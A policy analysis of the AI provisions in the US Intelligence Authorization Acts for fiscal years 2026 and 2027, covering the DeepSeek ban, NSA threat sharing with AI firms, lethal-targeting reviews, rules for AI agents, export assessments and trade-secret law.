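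The standards must include exceptions for national security purposes and research, along with rules for limiting the risk when someone uses an exception. A ban without exceptions would have interfered with the work of intelligence staff, who have reason to study a leading Chinese model. The statute lets the Director decide how broad the exceptions are.

It is also unclear whether the definition, which names an "application or service", includes a downloaded model. DeepSeek offers an app, but it has also released model weights that anyone can download and run on their own computers. Running the model on an American server avoids sending data to the company, although the model could still have security flaws or give biased answers.

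The same defense act has a broader ban for the Defense Department. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), section 1532 prohibits the department from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek or High Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek. The ban also covers systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Secretary can grant waivers case by case. Since the NSA and several other intelligence agencies belong to the department, they probably must follow both sets of rules.

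Two other AI proposals in the House bill have no counterpart in the enacted text. One would have harmonized policies on using classified data to train models, and the other would have sped up the review of AI systems before deployment. A third proposal became section 6621, which requires six agency heads to assess how successfully their agencies adopt emerging technologies. The House version named AI and required measures of safety and security, but the enacted version lets each agency focus on the technologies most relevant to it.

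### How Cotton and Warner presented the bill

The committee approved the bill in July 2025. *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes Intelligence Authorization Act* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025) mentions AI only in a list below Warner's and Cotton's statements, in one item about improving the agencies' capabilities and setting guidelines for procurement and use. Warner's statement stressed whistleblower protections, nuclear power for intelligence sites, biotechnology, and security after Salt Typhoon, a breach of American telecommunications networks. Cotton stressed reform of the Director's office, travel limits on adversaries' diplomats, and reviews of land purchases near intelligence facilities.

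Cotton and Warner again did not mention AI when the Senate passed the bill in October. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence quoted Cotton on Chinese military companies, foreign diplomats, food security and Iran. Warner spoke briefly about resources and oversight.

After the final vote in December, Warner said in a statement from his office that the bill would ensure that the agencies adopt AI "in a secure and responsible manner". By then the negotiators had removed three of his five AI sections, including the one with the most detailed safeguards. Cotton again emphasized reform, China and Iran and did not mention AI. The accompanying list left out the DeepSeek ban and the guidance against theft, although both would have fit Cotton's emphasis on China well.

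### Deadlines and evidence of compliance

The President signed the act on 18 December 2025, which sets the following deadlines:

| Duty | Section | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for removing DeepSeek | 6604 | 16 February 2026 |
| Strategy on emerging technologies | 6623 | 16 February 2026, with a copy to Congress within 30 days of completion |
| Measures of technology adoption | 6621 | 14 September 2026 |
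| List of AI systems suitable for reuse | 6602 | 18 December 2026 |
| Briefings to Congress on technology adoption | 6621 | 18 December 2026 |
| Guidance against AI theft | 6601 | None |
| Testing standards for AI models | 6603 | None |

By early December 2026 there was little public evidence that the agencies had carried out these duties. The Congressional Research Service summarized the four AI sections in April, two months after the DeepSeek deadline, without reporting any steps to implement them.

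That is weak evidence of noncompliance, because the agencies can meet most of these requirements without publishing anything. The Director can send the DeepSeek standards to the agencies privately, and the technology strategy goes to congressional committees. The theft guidance is the only product the act requires an agency to publish, but the NSA can restrict who receives it, and the act sets no deadline for it.

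## The bill for fiscal year 2027, under Cotton and Warner

The committee bill for fiscal year 2027, S. 4615, has a separate title on AI with eleven sections, 701 to 711. A few revive ideas that negotiators cut from earlier bills, but most cover subjects those bills barely touched, such as AI agents, export licenses and the review of lethal targeting. The bill has not become law, and House and Senate negotiators could still change or remove any of these sections.

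### Sharing intelligence with AI companies

Section 701 would give the NSA's AI Security Center 180 days to set up a three-year pilot program for sharing intelligence with AI developers and the companies that run their infrastructure. The Center would warn them about foreign attempts to break into their systems, tamper with training data, sabotage models or copy them through model extraction. It could also tell them when a foreign adversary was using their products for hacking, weapons design, surveillance or influence campaigns.

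Suppose the NSA intercepts messages showing that a foreign company has opened hundreds of accounts with an American developer to extract its model. The Center could remove the details that would reveal how the NSA got the messages and give the rest to the developer's security staff, who could look for the accounts and close them. The developer could use the intelligence only to counter malicious foreign activity of this kind, and would need permission to share it with anyone except intelligence agencies and other eligible companies. Anything the developer told the government in return would be exempt from public records requests.

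The bill would also bar the Center from using the program to set standards for AI development, to favor one company over a competitor, or to shut out a company because of its political views or those of its employees.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes the pilot as serving "frontier" developers, but the bill limits eligibility to those who supply AI services to an intelligence agency or the Defense Department. A leading developer without such a contract would be excluded, even if its models were attractive targets for theft. The bill also requires each participant to be "a United States citizen", which is a strange condition for a program aimed at companies and probably a drafting error.

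### A third attempt at the test-bed

Section 704 would restore the research test-bed that negotiators had cut from the two previous bills. The new version would also let researchers from companies and universities test an unreleased model in a secure environment if its developer agreed. The NSA would then share security guidance based on the tests, and the developer could decide whether to act on it. The committee hopes this guidance will persuade companies to take part, whereas the 2025 version offered possible incentives in government contracts.

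The section directs the NSA to use resources provided under President Biden's executive order on AI, although President Trump has revoked the order and the 2026 bill had replaced the reference to it. The committee may have restored the old wording by mistake. The instruction applies only as far as practicable, so the NSA could still build the test-bed, but it is unclear who would supply the computing power.

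### Lethal targeting

Most of the sections on the agencies' own use of AI came from Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat. The committee's report does not list the sponsors of the adopted amendments, but *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, from his office, lists four of his on AI. They correspond to sections 702, 705 and 706, and to the research projects in sections 707 and 708. Kelly argued that Congress should understand how the agencies use AI and build in safeguards "before problems arise".

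The negotiators on the 2026 act dropped a higher standard for AI that could contribute to lethal uses. Sections 702 and 706 rely on reviews and labels instead. The Director of National Intelligence would have 60 days to review the policies on using AI to produce intelligence for lethal targeting decisions, and 90 days to review every workflow that uses AI this way. The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the whole intelligence community, would study how frontier models could introduce bias or errors and how to catch them.

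A report to Congress would follow within 180 days. It would have to state:

- which AI tools the agencies use, and for which tasks;
- how much autonomy the tools have, and whether a person must review their output before it goes out;
- whether the agencies tell users about a tool's limits, such as the date when its training data ends.

Section 702 sets no minimum safeguards. The Director would issue whatever new policies he considered appropriate.

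Under Section 706, if a model identified a vehicle in a satellite image, for example, a label would have to show that AI was involved, which system was used, what its task was and whom to contact with questions. Without a label, an officer who saw the image later could mistake the model's identification for an analyst's. Kelly's office described the label as visible to all users, including military personnel. But the bill's requirement that the label remain visible covers only intelligence community systems, so an officer who received the image on a separate military network might not see it.

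### AI agents and novel uses

Section 703 deals with agentic systems, which it defines as systems that, given an objective, work out what actions to take and can carry them out directly on data, information systems or outside services. The definition excludes software that only advises a person.

The Director would have a year to review whether the agencies' login and permission systems are adequate for AI agents. For instance, an agent would have to identify itself as non-human, and the agency would have to be able to trace each of the agent's actions to the cleared person it was working for. Until the review was complete, the Director could not let departments outside the intelligence community use the community's information in their own agentic systems. This is one of the strictest rules in the title, but it would not stop the intelligence agencies from using agents.

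The Director would then issue guidance on agents. The Director would have to consider requiring logs of their actions, ways to reverse unauthorized actions, and monitoring for unexpected behavior, but could decide against specific measures.

The section also calls for a process to track security incidents involving the agencies' AI systems. This process is similar to the public incident database in the 2025 bill but much narrower, covering only compromises of a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. It would probably not cover a harmful mistake by an AI agent that nobody had tampered with.

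Several of these duties fall to the intelligence community's Chief AI Officer. According to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026), no statute establishes that post, and it is unclear whether anyone holds it today. The House bill would establish the post in law.

Under section 705, the Director would send Congress a classified report every 180 days on novel uses of AI that agencies were considering for the following year. A use would count as novel if it was missing from the agency's inventory of AI uses, broke a restriction in that inventory or qualified as high-impact AI. The reports would cover risks, tests still needed and expected cost increases. They would restore part of what Congress lost when negotiators removed the yearly inventory of high-impact AI from the 2026 bill.

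The bill would give Congress notice but no power to block a use. An agency might also escape the requirement by conceiving and deploying a new use between two reports, which could easily happen with ready-made commercial models.

### Research and the disclosure of flaws

Sections 707 and 708 assign two research projects to the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the intelligence community. The first would study how the agencies' use of AI could contribute to accidental escalation with another country. Researchers would simulate situations such as an automated system misclassifying an image when there is no time to check it. The second would examine what happens when a hostile AI system interacts directly with the agencies' own AI, and would include demonstrations with frontier models in an isolated environment.

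Both projects depend on available money. Work would have to begin within 90 days of enactment, with a briefing to Congress due by day 180. If the agency took the full 90 days to start, it would have only three months of research to report.

Section 710 concerns the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, through which the government decides whether to tell a vendor about a security flaw or keep it secret for its own use. The NSA would have 90 days to evaluate whether the process works for weaknesses in AI systems, including data poisoning, model extraction and attacks that get around a model's safety controls. If the process was inadequate and the weaknesses merited review, the NSA would have another 30 days to set up a suitable procedure. It would also have to consider whether reporting every such weakness would overwhelm vendors with notifications.

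The same section calls for a briefing on flaws that AI systems find in other software. Keeping a flaw secret makes sense only while adversaries are unlikely to discover it themselves. If criminals can use AI to find the same flaw within weeks, the case for telling the vendor is stronger.

### Assessments before AI exports

Section 709 would require an intelligence assessment before the Commerce Department licensed the export of certain AI technology. The requirement would cover American model weights, chipmaking equipment, and the advanced chips and related items in two categories of the department's control list. It would also apply before the United States joined an AI agreement with a foreign government.

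Suppose an American company applies to the Commerce Department for a license to sell advanced AI chips to a data center operator in a friendly country, and the operator also does business with Chinese firms. The National Intelligence Council would prepare an assessment for the Director, in coordination with the CIA, the NSA, the State Department's intelligence bureau and other agencies. The Director would send it to the President and the congressional intelligence committees at least 90 days before Commerce granted the license. If they received it on 1 March, Commerce could grant the license on 30 May at the earliest.

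The committee's report directs the Director to produce a similar assessment, with the same 90 days but fewer required contents.

| What the assessment must cover | Section 709 | Direction in the report |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient country's export controls | Yes | Yes |
| Its dealings with countries such as China and Russia | Yes | Yes |
| Known or suspected transfers of AI technology to those countries | Yes | No |
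| Consequences if the technology spread further | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the United States could detect leaks in near real time | Yes | No |
| Steps the recipient country could take to reduce the risks | Yes | Yes |
| How the agencies would check compliance with the license | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the export would reinforce American dominance in AI | Yes | No |
| Likely uses, including military use and surveillance | Yes | Yes |
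| Other current and planned agreements with the recipient's government | Yes | No |

For the chip sale, the most important parts of the assessment would probably be those on the operator's Chinese business and the chance of detecting a diversion. An unfavorable assessment would give the committees three months to question officials or press the President to refuse the license, but it would not block the license itself.

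The committee argued that a single export decision could weaken American military and intelligence advantages for years, and that the consequences would be hard to reverse. It was "unaware of any formal mechanism" that ensures a full assessment reaches the President and Congress before such a decision, although Congress already requires intelligence assessments for other sensitive exports. Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, wrote in his additional views that he had championed measures against the spread of AI technology to adversaries. Section 709 fits that description best, though he did not name it.

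The argument is strongest for model weights, which a recipient can copy without limit, and for very large chip sales. But the section has no minimum size and no exemption for close allies. A license for a small shipment to a British university would need the same assessment and 90 days as one for a huge data center. Exporters could reasonably object that such delays would send customers to foreign suppliers, which would work against the bill's stated policy of exporting American AI to trusted partners. A threshold based on computing power would answer much of this objection.

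The procedure also has gaps. Section 709 makes the Director, not Commerce, responsible for the assessment, so it is unclear whether a license would have to wait if the assessment was late. The section also does not require the Director to send a copy to Commerce, which makes the licensing decision. And because granting a license triggers the assessment, Commerce could avoid it by dropping the license requirement for a type of chip.

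### Models that generate sexual abuse material

Section 711 would bar an AI model from the agencies' national security systems if a federal court determined that the model had generated child sexual abuse material or nonconsensual intimate images. An agency head could also trigger the ban by confirming that a model failed federal risk guidelines on such content. Agencies would have 180 days to remove a banned model.

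An agency could keep the model despite the ban if it added safeguards and certified that they were sufficient, or if the agency head issued a waiver for national security or research. It could also give the provider a chance to fix the problem. Certifications and waivers would require notice to Congress within seven days. The ban applies to a "specific" model, so a provider's next version might need a new finding.

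### Protection against theft

In its report, the committee also directs the National Counterintelligence and Security Center and the FBI to develop a joint strategy for briefing AI companies and researchers on foreign threats. The briefings would cover nearly the same subjects as those in section 701, including espionage, sabotage and model extraction, but would also reach academic and nonprofit researchers and companies without government contracts. The committee recommends faster security clearances or one-time access to classified information for leading AI experts. Companies could volunteer information in return. The committee sets no deadline for the strategy.

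Sections 810 and 811 would change criminal law on trade secrets of every kind, including secret model weights. Economic espionage is the theft of a trade secret to benefit a foreign government, its agent or a "foreign instrumentality". That term covers organizations substantially owned or controlled by a foreign government. Both sections contain the same amendment, which would expand the term to include organizations domiciled in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. If an engineer stole model weights for a private Chinese startup, prosecutors would no longer need to prove that the Chinese government controlled the startup.

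Section 811 would also let prosecutors pursue thefts committed abroad if the victim was American or the thief used American communications or financial networks. It would create a new crime of knowingly sending a trade secret out of the country without authorization, punishable by up to five years in prison and a $5 million fine. An organization would be fined at least three times the value of the secret. The text doesn't require intent to harm the owner or help a foreign country, so it could apply to an employee who emails work files to a colleague abroad without permission.

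These changes would help most against someone who steals weights or source code. Model extraction is a harder case because the extractor collects answers the developer chose to provide, and American trade secret law generally permits reverse engineering. Courts might rule differently if the extractor used false identities or broke the terms of service.

Section 612 would extend the 2026 act's DeepSeek ban to all products and services from Chinese companies on any of three federal lists, which cover trade restrictions, investment restrictions and ties to the Chinese military. It would also require a security assessment before an agency bought certain information technology made in China, Hong Kong or Macau, or products from companies connected to the Chinese government. A Chinese AI developer on none of the lists would not fall under the extended ban, but its products might require an assessment.

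### What Cotton, Warner and the dissenters said

The committee voted on 20 May 2026, according to its report, although its press release is dated 21 May and describes the vote as taking place "today". In the release (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2026), Warner said the bill would increase both support for the agencies' use of AI and oversight of it, so that the technology kept the country safe "without creating unexpected vulnerabilities". He also mentioned Ukraine, prediction markets and payments for national security approvals.

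Cotton did not mention AI. He emphasized the ban on purchases from adversaries such as China, reviews of land deals near intelligence facilities, and a return to collecting foreign intelligence. The release overstates section 612 by describing it as a prohibition on products and services "made in Communist China", because agencies could still buy some of them after a security assessment.

Wyden, Heinrich and Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, voted against the bill. Ossoff published no explanation. Wyden's dissent concerns whistleblowers, contractors that sell location data, and Senate confirmation of senior officials. He and Heinrich also objected that the majority had prevented debate on certain classified activities. Neither dissent mentions AI, but the senators could not describe the classified activities in public.

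### The House bill

The House committee approved its own bill, H.R. 9624, by voice vote on 20 July 2026, according to BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service. Its chairman, Rick Crawford, an Arkansas Republican, said the bill had "a particularly strong focus on the global AI race". The House Intelligence Committee (2026) announced that the bill would significantly increase funding for the agencies' access to frontier models, for intelligence and cyber missions. The announcement is a rare public hint about secret AI spending, but Federal News Network noted that the unclassified text gives no figures.

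The two bills overlap on sharing information about AI threats and on the AI Security Center. The House Intelligence Committee wants to "codify and expand" the Center's role. Since the Center already has a basis in law, the House provision presumably changes its duties more than its legal status.

The House bill also revives the attempt to keep foreign researchers out of the National Laboratories. The 2025 committee bill would have banned them directly but allowed waivers. The new version would cut off National Intelligence Program money to the laboratories unless they denied entry to people from countries such as China, Russia and Iran.

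### Where the bill stands

The intelligence bill will probably move through Congress with the defense bill again. The House passed its defense bill 216 to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared that bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. By then, the two chambers were working to reconcile their texts, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

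There has been little sign of an agreement since then. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft spending bill, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), dates from 15 November. *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the spending bill by the committee's Republicans, still cites the Senate's own defense bill rather than a compromise. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists only the House version. If Congress does not finish before its term ends in early January 2027, both intelligence bills will lapse and the committees will have to introduce new ones.
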